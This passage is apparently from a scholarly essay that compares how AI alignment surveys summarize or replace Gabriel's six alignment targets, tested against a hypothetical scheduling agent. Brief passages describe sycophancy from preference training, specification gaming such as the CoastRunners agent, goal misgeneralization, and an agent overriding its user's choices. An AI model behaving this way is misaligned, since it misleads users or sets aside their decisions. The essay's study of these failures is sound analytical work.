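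They say more about values in a later discussion of the boundaries of alignment, where they cite Gabriel again. They write that systems should align with "value-neutral human preferences" and also with moral considerations. They call the latter effort value alignment, and credit Gabriel's article and *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021), a book chapter he wrote with Vafa Ghazavi. This is much closer to his conclusion than the list is, because it combines what people want with moral limits. It also contradicts the list, in which revealed preferences are a kind of intention. Here intentions are a kind of preference, since their example of a value-neutral preference is a person's intention that a system carry out a task.

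"Value-neutral" is an odd description of intentions, since a person can intend to defraud a neighbour. Ji and colleagues understand this. In the same discussion they observe that a system that obeys a malicious user is aligned with that user and still threatens society, and they look to public policy for a remedy. They treat this as a problem for AI safety more broadly rather than for alignment, whereas Gabriel treats it as a reason to reject intentions as the final target. Both positions are coherent, but someone who reads only the survey will not learn that the malicious user has been used to argue about what alignment should mean.

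Ji and colleagues treat disagreement better than their one-line definition of ethicality suggests. The definition refers to "global moral standards", but they doubt that universally consistent values exist, and they cite the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's claim that modern society has no unified standard. They are also warier of Schwartz's values than Shen and colleagues are, because psychological scales come from a particular period and may not hold across times and cultures. To give everyone fair representation, they suggest combining RLHF with methods from social choice, the theory of how to turn individual preferences into collective decisions. Social choice is one of Gabriel's three ways of finding principles. They also favour revising the values in AI systems over time, which fits their picture of alignment as a cycle where evaluation updates the requirements for the next round of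 training.

When space is short, surveys keep only RICE. Ji and colleagues' survey puts the four principles in its abstract, and later surveys have adopted them. *对齐的理论、技术与评估 (Theories, Techniques, and Evaluation of AI Alignment)* (Ji, Qiu et al., 2024), a Chinese-language conference paper by four of the survey's authors, also lists four key objectives near the start of its abstract, beginning with robustness.

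### Gabriel's own version with three items

Gabriel has shortened the typology himself, and to nearly the same three items. Gabriel and Ghazavi write that AI researchers give "three prominent answers" to the question of what to align with:

- Some researchers choose instructions, and try to put as much safety information as possible into the orders a system receives. Russell calls this the standard model.
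- Others choose the user's true intentions. Work on learned reward functions has this aim, as do proposals that borrow from contract theory to help an agent understand the implied meaning of a request.
- Russell and others choose human preferences, which a system might infer from behaviour.

Gabriel and Ghazavi's short version doesn't excuse Ji and colleagues', because the two differ in important ways. Gabriel and Ghazavi describe what one research community tends to say, so they don't imply that the options end there, and they present instructions, intentions and preferences as rivals. In the next paragraph they add that all three can be "misinformed, irrational, or unethical", which leads them to recommend values. Ji and colleagues cite this chapter, so they had access to a short version that avoided both of their mistakes.

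Two of the missing targets appear elsewhere in the chapter. Interests become part of value, which Gabriel and Ghazavi take to include well-being along with autonomy, justice, care and virtue. Informed preferences come up when they discuss how to serve many people at once and describe "coherent extrapolated volition", a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that AI should follow what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and had become more like the people they wish to be. This is an idealized preference for a whole group, whereas Gabriel considers idealized preferences mainly for one person in his 2020 article.

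The chapter also uses Hume's objection to support the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thesis, rather than to argue against informed preferences. Bostrom's thesis is that any level of intelligence is compatible with any goal, so a very capable machine need not be benevolent. The idea is the same, but it is applied to machines instead of people, so someone who read only the chapter wouldn't connect it with what people want.

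Two of the short version's three complaints about preferences, that they can be misinformed or irrational, are arguments for informed preferences, because better information and clearer thinking would fix both problems. Only the third, that preferences can be unethical, is an argument for values. A careful reader might ask why AI shouldn't simply serve people's corrected preferences, and the chapter doesn't directly answer that question where it comes up.

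### Lists by an economist and an ethicist

Papers outside the alignment surveys also shorten the typology. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022), a discussion paper from the Centre for Economic Policy Research, lists all six targets in a footnote. Korinek and Balwit write that a system could align with a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values, "among other options", and refer readers to Gabriel for more. The list drops only the word "expressed" before "intentions", and it clearly presents intentions as one of the targets rather than as the general class.

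The problem is the preceding sentence, where they say that the alternative definitions of alignment have a "similar flavor". Gabriel wrote the article to show that these definitions differ. An economist with no reason to look further would conclude that the choice between them is a matter of taste, though it decides whether Dana's colleague has a witness.

Korinek and Balwit focus more on the distinction between direct and social alignment. A directly aligned system pursues its operator's goals regardless of the effects on others, while a socially aligned system pursues the goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, learns that it is sharply increasing political polarization, and carries on. His model succeeds at direct alignment but fails at social alignment. This distinction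 concerns whose goals count, which is largely independent of the question behind Gabriel's list, at least in its simplest case, of which of one person's attitudes or interests count. The footnote accompanies their discussion of direct alignment, where values defined by a society fit awkwardly.

Korinek and Balwit's two categories also don't help much with Dana's nights, where most of the harm is to her alone. To resolve that case, they would have to decide what her goals are. They lean towards an economist's answer, describing goals as an ordering of outcomes and saying that observers can infer them from actions. They add that people have competing aims that shift over time, and may therefore act in ways that no utility function fits. They list identifying the principal's goals as the first of three places where alignment can fail. Informed preferences and interests are two theories of what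 identifying those goals might involve, but Korinek and Balwit mention them only in the footnote.

Li (2026) makes nearly the opposite choice in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, a research brief for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich. She names four of Gabriel's targets (preferences, instructions, interests and values) but omits intentions, which many technical researchers would name first. She calls the four "distinct from one another", which is the point Korinek and Balwit miss. She also says that they "serve different purposes in alignment", which makes them sound like tools for different jobs. Gabriel treats them as competing answers until he reaches values, and only then uses principles to assign each of the others a place.

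Elsewhere in the brief, Li distinguishes revealed preferences from ideal ones, and she defines ideal preferences much as Gabriel does. She credits both ideas to the economist Paul Samuelson, which is surprising for ideal preferences, since his theory concerns the choices people actually make. Someone who reads the whole brief can therefore identify five of the six targets, but not from the list alone.

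She also gives good reasons to doubt that behaviour reveals preferences, which Gabriel doesn't give, or gives only briefly. People's actions often differ from their stated attitudes, and someone may act against a value because circumstances constrain them or because they are trading it off against another. In an experiment she cites, about half the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference cannot explain.

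Elsewhere in the brief, Li cites Gabriel for reasoning from preferences to underlying values on the grounds that well-being increases as people get what they prefer. Gabriel's article argues against that claim about well-being, and Li herself reports a page earlier, from other sources, that preferences can be misinformed or adapted to constrained circumstances.

| Short version | Targets named | How the authors relate them | Objections attached to the list |
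|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences | Categories of intentions | None |
| Gabriel and Ghazavi | Instructions, intentions, preferences, then values | Three common answers and a better one | The common answers can be misinformed, irrational or unethical |
| Korinek and Balwit | All six | Alternatives with a similar flavour | None |
| Li | Preferences, instructions, interests, values | Distinct, with different purposes | None in the list; many to preferences elsewhere |

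### What fits in one sentence

Lack of space doesn't explain the omissions. Korinek and Balwit name all six targets in nine words. Ji and colleagues use 13 of their 31 words for brief explanations, and adding "informed preferences, interests and values" would have taken five more.

A 30-word sentence can summarize the typology much better: "Gabriel (2020) asks whether AI should align with instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests or values, and argues for fairly chosen principles that leave room for personal direction." It includes every target, presents them as alternatives, and gives both parts of his conclusion.

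The definitions are harder to fit, and some matter more than others. Most people will guess roughly what an instruction is, and "informed preferences" is almost self-explanatory. "Interests" and "values" are misleading, because in ordinary English a person's interests can be hobbies and a person's values can be anything they care about. An author with room for a few more words should use them for Gabriel's definitions of these two.

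A sentence that lists the alignment targets cannot also cover the objections to them. Those need a second sentence, but it can be short, since Gabriel and Ghazavi explain in a single clause why instructions, intentions and preferences are not enough.

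## Replacing six targets with three levels

In an August 2023 survey, Yao and colleagues at Microsoft Research Asia drew up their own categories instead of shortening Gabriel's list. They ask the same question as Gabriel, what AI should align with, and answer it by sorting existing work on language models into three levels (human instructions, human preferences and human values). They also trace what they call the evolution from one level to the next.

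### The levels and their training data

At the level of human instructions, the goal is a model that completes the varied tasks people give it. Yao and colleagues expect only narrowly correct results at this level, whether or not people like them. Each training example contains an instruction that describes a task, an input, and the output the model should produce. Developers train the model to produce outputs like these. No dataset can cover every possible instruction, so researchers add tasks (61 in one 2021 dataset, 1,836 in a later one), reword the prompts and include worked examples, hoping the model will handle requests that weren't in its training data.

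At the level of human preferences, the model should also carry out its tasks "in a way that can maximize human preferences and profits". Yao and colleagues explain that they mainly mean generic preferences that show in behaviour, such as a taste for well-organized answers and a friendly style. They describe three kinds of data that can represent these preferences:

- Demonstrations, in which people write the answers they would want. For InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, people wrote answers to 13,000 instructions.
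- Feedback, in which people compare or rank a model's answers, as in RLHF.
- Synthetic feedback, in which a model does the rater's job. One method creates comparisons automatically from rules of thumb, for example that larger models with more and better examples in their prompts tend to answer better.

Yao and colleagues call human values the most advanced level and define them as a comprehensive measurement of what is good, what is bad and what ought to be done "in terms of the whole human collective". Because this is so abstract, researchers turn it into principles, which an aligned model should follow in ways that maximize the welfare of all humans. One popular set is HHH (helpful, honest and harmless), which Anthropic researchers proposed in 2021. Other researchers use social norms, often written as short rules about whether an everyday action is acceptable. Yao and colleagues favour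 theories from social science, either Schwartz's values or moral foundations theory, which groups human morality into five pairs such as care/harm and loyalty/betrayal.

Developers can train on principles in two ways. They can collect behaviour that fits the principles, for example by asking raters which of two answers is less harmful. They can also use the principles directly. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic gives a model a written list of principles, prompts it to criticize and revise its own harmful answers, and then trains on the revisions.

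The second level, preferences, overlaps a good deal with the third, values. Yao and colleagues give "no offensive content" as an example of a generic preference, but not being offensive is part of being harmless, which they list under values. They also list a benchmark for truthfulness under preferences and honesty under values. In one project at the third level, raters chose the more helpful and less harmful answers "according to their own understanding" of those words, which would produce data much like preference data.

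The two levels differ mainly in whether somebody has made the standard explicit, while Gabriel distinguishes preferences from values by what gives a standard its authority. A rater's dislike of insults doesn't gain moral authority when a developer adds it to a list of principles.

### Where the six targets go

| Gabriel's target | Place in the three levels | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Human instructions | The goal becomes the ability to do tasks |
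| Expressed intentions | None | Understanding a request is part of following it |
| Revealed preferences | Human preferences | Raters' shared tastes replace one person's choices |
| Informed preferences | None | A trace survives in the meaning of "helpful" |
| Interests | None | Only phrases about profits and welfare remain |
| Values | Human values | The standard belongs to all of humanity |

Both typologies include instructions, but Gabriel worries about a capable agent that obeys too literally, while Yao and colleagues worry about a model that can't follow the request at all. Dana's agent could fail in the first way by deleting the board meeting, or in the second by being unable to use her calendar. The survey's definition of its first level clearly covers a model that can't follow the request. Whether it also covers one that obeys too literally depends on the training examples, because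 the person who writes the correct output also decides what the instruction meant. The data will reflect Dana's intentions only if that person takes them into account.

The group's descriptions of InstructGPT show how easily intentions can be absorbed into another category. Yao and colleagues discuss the model's training data under human preferences. *On the Essence and Prospect*, which three of the same researchers co-wrote, describes the same training as alignment with users' intentions, represented by raters' labels, for the sake of HHH. The data are the same in both accounts, so the choice of target must come from the people describing them.

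The preferences at the second level are generic, whereas Gabriel's revealed preferences belong to the person the agent serves. Dana has put off three hospital check-ups, so an agent that follows her revealed preferences puts off the fourth. Raters know nothing about her habits, and most would probably prefer an agent that keeps hospital appointments. Generic preferences therefore correct some of the self-destructive choices that Gabriel worries about, but they also leave out what is distinctive about Dana, such as her loyalty to one client. They do not correct a prejudice that most raters share, and synthetic feedback may not reveal any particular person's preferences.

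The three levels keep little of the informed-preferences target. Under HHH, Yao and colleagues expect a helpful model to ask for information it needs and to correct ill-informed requests. A helpful agent would tell Dana that she has two unopened messages and let her decide about the calls and the check-up. An agent aligned with her informed preferences would instead make the decision she would have made after reading them. Telling her is usually better, since she may know something the agent doesn't, but it works only when she is available to answer.

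The survey mentions interests only in phrases and gives them no level of their own. Its second level uses "profits", an odd word for what a person gets from a chatbot. It may be a translation of the Chinese word *liyi*, which can mean interest, benefit or profit. If so, a model at the second level should maximize people's preferences and interests together. Gabriel introduces interests because they can conflict with preferences, but the survey gives no rule for resolving those conflicts.

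The third level, the "welfare of all humans", looks more like Gabriel's category of interests added up across everybody than like his category of values. An agent that maximized total welfare would have to count Dana's own health, so it might well refuse to book her four nights of work, whereas Mill's principle leaves that choice to her. It could also punish the innocent scapegoat in Gabriel's example if that made enough other people safer. It would ignore animals and the natural world except where they affect people, although Gabriel considers it an advantage of values that they can include both.

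The definition also covers what *ought* to be done, and some of the principles Yao and colleagues describe don't maximize anything. Honesty, for example, sometimes makes people worse off, and Yao and colleagues don't say whether a model should then be honest or maximize total welfare.

### Why move up a level

Yao and colleagues move beyond the first level because a technically correct answer can still be too brief, hard to read, partly invented or abusive. They move beyond the second mostly because of two problems with learning from raters. First, raters judge a limited number of ordinary answers, which makes it hard for a model to learn patterns that hold in new situations. Second, raters are biased, inconsistent and sometimes in conflict, so a trained model may handle similar questions differently. Jing Yao, the survey's first author, gave the same two reasons in a plain-language summary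 for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute in October 2023. Yao and colleagues hope that explicit principles will help with both problems, because a principle can cover cases nobody has rated.

Some of this resembles Gabriel's practical objections, since he too points out that behaviour reveals little about rare situations. But his main case against preferences is moral. If a developer could obtain unlimited and perfectly consistent ratings, that would resolve both of the survey's complaints but not Gabriel's moral objections, because people could still consistently prefer things that harm themselves or others. If every rater believed that poor patients should wait longer than rich ones, a model trained on their ratings would be unjust even though it was stable and generalized well.

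The reverse case is also a problem for the survey's argument. "Always favour the company that built the model" is a short principle that applies almost everywhere and never varies between raters, so it generalizes better and is more stable than a set of inconsistent ratings. The survey's two reasons therefore support explicit principles of any kind, and Yao and colleagues also need a moral reason to show that the principles should express human values. They plainly care about moral results, since they discuss discrimination and toxic language at length. But when they explain why preferences are not enough, they treat people's biases as flaws in the training data, alongside inconsistency.

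The survey also argues that tracing how alignment goals evolved can help identify the most essential one, and it compares this evolution with human education. But a trend in what researchers wanted doesn't show that they were right, and the survey's dates don't fit the trend very well either. The earliest instruction datasets it lists date from 2021, after a 2019 project that learned from people's preferences and after the 2020 collections of moral judgments it cites. The levels make better sense as a ranking by ambition than as a chronology.

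Yao and colleagues want the final value system to be scientific, comprehensive, stable in extreme cases and proven in practice. These four criteria leave out Gabriel's main requirement, fairness to people who disagree. They come close to it when they object that a small number of researchers wrote many of HHH's rules without enough discussion. They also note that values differ between countries and change over time. Gabriel responds to the same worry by looking for a fair procedure, while they recommend Schwartz's theory and moral foundations theory, which they say social scientists have shown to be effective. Shen and colleagues' review makes the same shift from moral to psychological values. Moral foundations theory can explain why Dana's colleague would feel betrayed if she missed the hearing, but not how much that should weigh against the report.

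Their other criticism of HHH is better, and Gabriel would probably welcome it. Nobody has settled which of the three goals should take priority when they conflict. Yao and colleagues want training methods to state such priorities explicitly, because small differences in priority can produce very different behaviour in a dilemma. Gabriel likes Mill's and Asimov's principles partly because they set priorities. But he is mainly interested in priority between a person's wishes and the limits on them, whereas Yao and colleagues discuss priority among the values themselves.

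### A chart without trade-offs

A chart near the end of the survey compares the three goals. Its columns cover basic ability, human profits and safety, with the last two divided into "behavior" and "values". In the accompanying text, Yao and colleagues contrast a model's surface behaviour with the principles behind it.

| Goal | Basic ability | Profits: behaviour | Profits: values | Safety: behaviour | Safety: values |
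|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human instructions | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Human preferences | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Human values | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A further row lists challenges for aligning models with values, including comprehensiveness and stability.

The chart clearly presents the authors' view that training a model only to follow instructions makes it capable but gives no assurance about safety, and that adding preference data produces good behaviour without a principle behind it. This is a useful warning to developers who stop after instruction training.

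The table is a misleading account of alignment targets because every row keeps all the benefits of the row above. If values offered everything preferences did and two things more, nobody would choose preferences. Gabriel's steps, however, have drawbacks. Moving to informed preferences means giving up a purely empirical method, and moving from interests to values means an agent will sometimes act against the interests of the person it serves. Dana loses something when her agent puts the hearing back on her calendar, even if the agent is right to do so.

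The survey contains the same conflict. According to its description of HHH, a harmless model should refuse dangerous requests even if this fails to satisfy the user, so a model at the highest level will sometimes do worse on instructions and preferences than a model at a lower one. The chart cannot show this. Its third row also describes what aligning a model with values would achieve if researchers managed to do it. Yao and colleagues admit in the text that work at this level was only beginning, and that Constitutional AI still trains a model on examples of the principles rather than on the principles themselves.

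### One citation and two similar definitions

Gabriel's typology would have been an obvious starting point for a survey about what to align with, but the body of the September 2023 version cites him only once, in the introduction. There, Yao and colleagues write that aligning models with humans has attracted many research efforts. They cite Gabriel's article and a 2021 paper on language agents by Zachary Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind as examples, without mentioning his six targets. Shortly afterwards, they write that different alignment goals require different methods and have different consequences. This is close to Gabriel's thesis, but they credit only Kenton and colleagues.

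Even so, the survey's definition of values resembles Gabriel's. He treats values roughly as facts about what is good or bad and what people should promote. Yao and colleagues also define them in terms of good and bad and what ought to be done. Their bibliography includes his article, so they may have had this passage in mind.

The resemblance doesn't prove that they borrowed it. Philosophers commonly explain values in terms of goodness and obligation, and half of the definition could have come from Schwartz, whose values the survey describes as standards for deciding what is good or bad. Yao and colleagues cite nobody for the definition itself.

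The differences between the two matter more than the question of origin. Gabriel's account of the sixth target ends with the words "as defined by the individual or society", which raises the question of which individual or society. Yao and colleagues refer to the whole human collective, as if it had a single view. They also call values a "measurement", which suits a training method that needs a score, whereas Gabriel hopes that principles will often replace simple maximization.

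### The group's later work

The researchers kept working on values and largely dropped the lower levels. *Value FULCRA*, a November 2023 paper by an overlapping team, is about placing language models on a spectrum of "basic human values", the kind of theory the survey had recommended. Its introduction cites Kenton and colleagues, the InstructGPT paper and the team's own survey for the growing interest in value alignment, then calls how to define and formalize values "a largely unexplored problem". That is fair about formalizing values but less so about defining them, which Gabriel had discussed at length three years earlier.

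*On the Essence and Prospect* (2024) uses Gabriel much more. Its section on alignment goals adopts his division of the problem into normative and technical halves, and cites him for a list of goals that range from instructions, intentions and preferences to interests and values, followed by "and so on". The list restores intentions and interests, at least by name. It leaves out informed preferences, unless "preferences" is meant to include them, and the survey gives no definitions or objections. The survey adds HHH as another popular goal and criticizes most researchers for developing alignment methods without asking which goal is best.

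Their formal definition of alignment doesn't distinguish between the goals either. It gives a person H and an agent A utility functions, U_H and U_A, which assign a number to every action. The agent is aligned if it ranks actions as the person does, so that U_A(y₁) > U_A(y₂) whenever U_H(y₁) > U_H(y₂). The authors say these functions capture what H wants and also act as "a sort of values".

Dana's wants and values differ. If U_H represents her wants, an aligned agent cancels the hearing, but if it represents her moral judgment and she thinks she ought to testify, the agent keeps it. U_H could also represent her interests, as could the hidden goal θ in CIRL, so the definition doesn't help anyone choose among the three.

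The survey also proposes measuring misalignment as the average gap, over pairs of actions, between H's difference in utility and A's. This measure is stricter than the definition. An agent that gave every action twice Dana's score would rank actions as she does, and so count as aligned, but its measured misalignment would be above zero.

The reasons for going beyond preferences are somewhat closer to Gabriel's. The 2024 survey says that models aligned with instructions or preferences still lack intrinsic knowledge of what is truly good, a criticism of the target as well as the data. It connects this problem with specification gaming, in which a system exploits loopholes in its objective, as the CoastRunners agent did. As a remedy, it suggests drawing on ethics, theories of value and "societal well-being". The longer preprint explicitly says that existing methods overlook interests, well-being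 and values, but the conference version drops that sentence.

The 2024 survey also changes the standard itself, recommending "socialization alignment", in which a model follows the values and norms of the society where people use it. This is closer to Gabriel's "individual or society" than the 2023 standard, the whole human collective, was, and it fits better with the survey's observation that alignment goals vary with time and culture.

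A footnote refers readers to the 2023 survey for more discussion of alignment goals. Readers who follow it go from a list with five of Gabriel's terms to a scheme with three levels, and find no definition of intentions or interests in either place.

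## Surveys that use other goals or omit the typology

Yao and colleagues replaced Gabriel's list but still made the choice of target the subject of their survey. A month later, in September 2023, Tianhao Shen and colleagues at Tianjin University covered that choice in a few lines. Following Schwartz, they describe human values as the beliefs, goals and standards that guide people's lives, and note that there are many kinds. They call a thorough discussion of these values "beyond the scope" of their survey and adopt HHH, the goals of being helpful, honest and harmless.

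The survey's bibliography does not include Gabriel's 2020 article, but it does include several papers he co-wrote. The closest in subject is the one on language agents by Kenton and colleagues, which the survey cites when it calls a language model an agent.

They were brief because they think earlier surveys concentrate too much on outer alignment, the task of choosing a training objective that matches human values. They want more attention for inner alignment, which means making sure that a trained system pursues that objective, and for research on how a model's internal workings produce its behaviour.

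### Alignment with undefined values

Their definition of alignment still depends on the subject they set aside. On their account, an AI agent is aligned when the objective its developers chose and the objective it actually learned both match human values. They admit that this is somewhat imprecise because it leaves human values undefined, which they attribute to the social and technical difficulty of the problem.

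The gap affects inner alignment too. Suppose developers train Dana's agent to carry out users' intentions, and the intentions in the training examples always happen to be good for the users. The agent might learn to look after people's health instead, and would then refuse to book her four nights of work. Tianhao Shen and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which a system trained on the right objective learns a different one that only shows in new situations. This is a failure if intentions were the right target, but if interests were, the agent has learned a better goal than the one its developers intended.

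Their history of the field starts with the passage from Wiener that Gabriel also cites, about the purpose we really desire, and goes on to Russell's 2014 call for AI that is "provably aligned with human values". They present the two quotations as one tradition, although the goal is a purpose in the first and a set of values in the second. Gabriel lined up quotations like these to show that their goals differ.

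They also consider the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, on which a system is aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. They find this too general because almost all AI models are trying to do what their creators want. That claim is hard to reconcile with their own worry that systems may pursue goals nobody set for them. A better objection would be that "wants" is ambiguous, since it could refer to what Dana means when she speaks, what her record shows, or what she would choose after opening her two messages.

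They come closest to Gabriel's concerns in a list of difficulties in their section on outer alignment. They ask, but do not answer, whether developers should align a system with every culture or only some, and how to make the result fair when cultures differ. This problem leads Gabriel to look for fair procedures.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The survey by Tianhao Shen and colleagues does include one idea related to informed preferences, Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition". It lists this and his "creating friendly AI" among existing definitions of alignment but explains neither.

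The second is the proposal, described in Gabriel and Ghazavi's chapter, that AI should follow an idealized version of what people want. Yudkowsky wanted a very powerful AI to act on these idealized, or extrapolated, wishes where they are coherent, meaning where different people's wishes agree.

Like informed preferences, the proposal replaces what people want with a corrected version. But it goes beyond correcting information and reasoning, because it also corrects for character by imagining people as they wish to be. Even with both messages open, Dana still wants to miss the hearing, but if she wishes she were braver, the extrapolated Dana might testify. Extrapolation can therefore change a person's ends, which Hume thought information could not do. However, a man who wishes he were more ruthless would have a more ruthless extrapolated self, so extrapolation improves only people who wish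 to be better.

Requiring agreement would probably filter out the ruthless man's wish, along with many harmless ones. The wishes that remain may be too general to give much guidance, which is the problem Gabriel saw with an overlapping consensus.

Readers can't learn any of this from a name alone. Someone who sees both definitions in the same paragraph cannot tell that a system built to Christiano's would cancel the hearing and one built to Yudkowsky's might not. The survey also doesn't use the idea in its own definition or in the goals it adopts.

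The survey does include something like informed preferences, but as a training method. Tianhao Shen and colleagues point out that human raters cannot give useful feedback on work beyond their own ability. The survey therefore reviews proposals for scalable oversight, which extend what a human supervisor can judge, for example by breaking a task into parts that a person can check or having AI systems debate the answer. A rater with such help has more information and makes fewer errors of reasoning, the two corrections that define informed preferences. However, the purpose is to judge an answer accurately, not to find out what the user would want if she knew the facts.

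### Three qualities of a response

Tianhao Shen and colleagues define the three HHH goals as follows:

- A helpful model does a harmless task, or answers a harmless question, as concisely, efficiently and clearly as it can.
- An honest model gives accurate information, makes its uncertainty clear, and does not mislead people about its own abilities or internal states.
- A harmless model politely refuses harmful requests and produces no harmful content, whatever the input.

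These are good qualities in an assistant, but they don't settle what the assistant should align with. In Dana's case, all six versions of her agent could pass for helpful, and the literal one, which deletes everything, is the most concise and efficient. All six could also give her an accurate list of what they cancelled, because honesty limits how an agent may deal with her, whatever it is trying to do for her.

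"Harmless" looks more promising because it rules some things out, but someone has to decide what counts as harm. If harm to oneself counts, the agent should refuse to book the four nights, as an agent serving her interests would. If only harm to others counts, it should leave that decision to her, as Mill's principle does. The hearing is a harder case because Dana's colleague loses a witness if Dana stays away, and most people would call that a harm only if they thought the colleague had a claim on her testimony. Defining "harm" therefore still requires choosing between interests and values.

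The survey defines helpfulness only for harmless tasks, which puts harmlessness first and gives the definition roughly the same structure as Mill's principle. This partly answers Yao and colleagues' objection that nobody had ranked the three goals, but the survey doesn't rank honesty.

The reasoning behind HHH addresses the question of a target. *AI Safety in Generative AI Large Language Models*, the July 2024 survey by Jaymari Chua and colleagues in Australia, reports an argument from an appendix of the 2021 HHH paper. In that argument, an AI system is aligned with a person if its only desire is to see the person's desires satisfied or, in terms of preferences, if the two rank possible outcomes in the same order. The conclusion is that a helpful, honest and harmless assistant is aligned, because it will always act in a way that satisfies the person's interests.

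That argument names a target, but it treats desires, preferences and interests as one thing. Gabriel's case for moving beyond preferences depends on distinguishing them. Dana, for example, desires to work through the night, but doing so is not in her interest. Tianhao Shen and colleagues' survey presents HHH without the appendix, so it omits even this partial answer.

The data behind HHH also come from people's choices. According to Chua and colleagues, the Anthropic researchers first trained a preference model on ranked material from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using signals such as upvotes. They then collected about 6,000 comparisons from US-based contractors on Amazon Mechanical Turk to find out which models people preferred. Reddit users can upvote a good joke as well as a helpful answer, so using upvotes this way assumes that they mostly track helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

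Chua and colleagues discuss sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with a user against the evidence. A study they summarize found that the human comparisons used in training tend to favour answers that match the user's existing views, so training for helpfulness can make a model less honest. Informed preferences are clearly relevant here, because people like an answer that confirms what they believe, but many would like it less if they knew it was wrong. Chua and colleagues mention informed preferences earlier in the same chapter but don't connect them to sycophancy.

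For Sparrow, a dialogue system from 2022, DeepMind researchers adopted the goals of being helpful, correct and harmless and made them more definite by breaking them down into 23 rules, such as a ban on threatening statements. They asked people to lure the system into breaking a rule, and trained a second model on judgments of whether it had. These rules are closer to Gabriel's principles than "harmless" is. But the researchers drew them from earlier work on the harms of language models and from legal expertise inside Google, which falls short of a procedure that people with different beliefs could accept as fair.

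Rules against harm also assume that a system notices the harm. *Strong and weak alignment of large language models with human values* (Khamassi, Nahon and Chatila, 2024) tested whether ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot notice threats to human values, using seven prompts. All three chatbots did well on three questions that asked directly about dignity. On four scenarios that involved a value without naming it, ChatGPT failed every time, Copilot succeeded once, and Gemini had mixed results on two and failed the other two. Because the test used only seven prompts and developers have since replaced those models, the results are weak evidence about current systems.

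Khamassi and colleagues draw a more durable distinction between alignment with moral values and getting a system to reach the objectives a person intended, which they think requires understanding the task but not values. Dana's agent needs to understand the task to keep the board meeting, but it needs to understand what she owes a colleague to keep the hearing. This is Gabriel's distinction between intentions and values. Khamassi and colleagues cite Ji and colleagues' survey for its four RICE principles, but the distinction is hard to find in that survey.

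### Human expectations

Other surveys use a looser word than "values". *Aligning Large Language Models with Human* (Yufei Wang, Wanjun Zhong and colleagues, 2023), a survey from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, mostly refers to "human expectations". An expectation can be a prediction, as when a teacher expects a pupil to cheat, or a demand, as when the teacher expects honesty. If expectations are predictions, a model meets them by doing whatever people have got used to. If they are demands, one has to ask who is making them and whether they are reasonable. The survey also uses "preferences" and "values", and it does not cite Gabriel's article.

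Their survey covers data, training and evaluation. It defines an instruction in the data as a pair, I = (x, y), where x is the input and y the response. This definition is sensible for people who build datasets, but it makes the correct answer part of the instruction. Gabriel's objection to instructions is that what a person says can differ from what they want done. Under this definition the two cannot differ, because whoever wrote y has already decided what the person wants.

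Often no person wrote y. The survey's overview of aligned models includes Alpaca, a 2023 model trained on data from an earlier OpenAI model, without new human annotation. Alpaca's makers checked the results themselves. Any human expectations Alpaca learned came mostly through the earlier model. The overview also includes Dromedary, which learned from answers that a language model generated under 16 handwritten principles meant to make them useful, ethical and reliable. The overview therefore uses "aligned" both for models that follow explicit principles and for models that imitate another system.

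The standard is just as loose in evaluation, where researchers increasingly ask a strong model such as GPT-4 to pick the better of two answers. Yufei Wang and colleagues report several biases in these judges, which tend to favour the answer shown first and to favour their own answers over those of other models. One study found that they prefer answers with factual errors to answers that are short or ungrammatical. Researchers can correct some of this by swapping the order of the answers, or by scoring accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. But a team that has not said what the answers should conform to cannot tell which of the judge's preferences are biases, since a preference for long answers, for example, is a fault only if users don't want them.

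The question of whose expectations matter comes up once in the survey by Yufei Wang and colleagues, in a discussion of translating training data. To train a model in another language, developers can translate an English instruction and have a strong model answer it in the new language, which may preserve cultural patterns but can produce weak answers. They can also have the model answer in English and translate the result, which gives better answers but loses those cultural patterns. The survey describes this as a trade-off in data quality, but it is also a choice between the expectations of two groups of people.

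In *A Comprehensive Survey of LLM Alignment Techniques* (2024), Zhichao Wang, Bin Bi and colleagues at Salesforce use four terms for the goal of alignment in the opening pages. The abstract uses "human expectation", the introduction uses "human values" and then "human preferences", and the account of InstructGPT uses the intent of users. They then classify 33 papers under 13 headings, all of which concern method.

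The training objective they give shows what the headings leave out. In RLHF, developers adjust a model to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. The second term measures how far the model π has moved from its starting model, π_ref, and β sets how strongly the formula penalizes that change. (The InstructGPT team suggested a β between 0.01 and 0.02.) A target enters this formula almost entirely through r. The headings cover whether r scores whole answers or single words, whether developers train it separately, and which measure of distance they use, but not what r is supposed to measure. The closest heading covers whether the feedback came from humans, as in 29 of the papers, or from AI, as in the other four. No heading covers which humans gave the feedback.

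It matters which humans a model is aligned with, because humans disagree. Zhichao Wang and colleagues report that the raters who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and that a separate group of raters did so 77.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues consider these rates notably high, and they may be for such a difficult task, but the raters still disagreed on roughly one comparison in four.

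Their treatment of a method called Nash learning shows how a question about fairness can turn into a question about engineering. The usual reward model gives each answer a score, and they note that scores cannot accommodate inconsistent human judgments. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. The reward model's best fit is to score all three answers equally, which predicts an even split on every pair.

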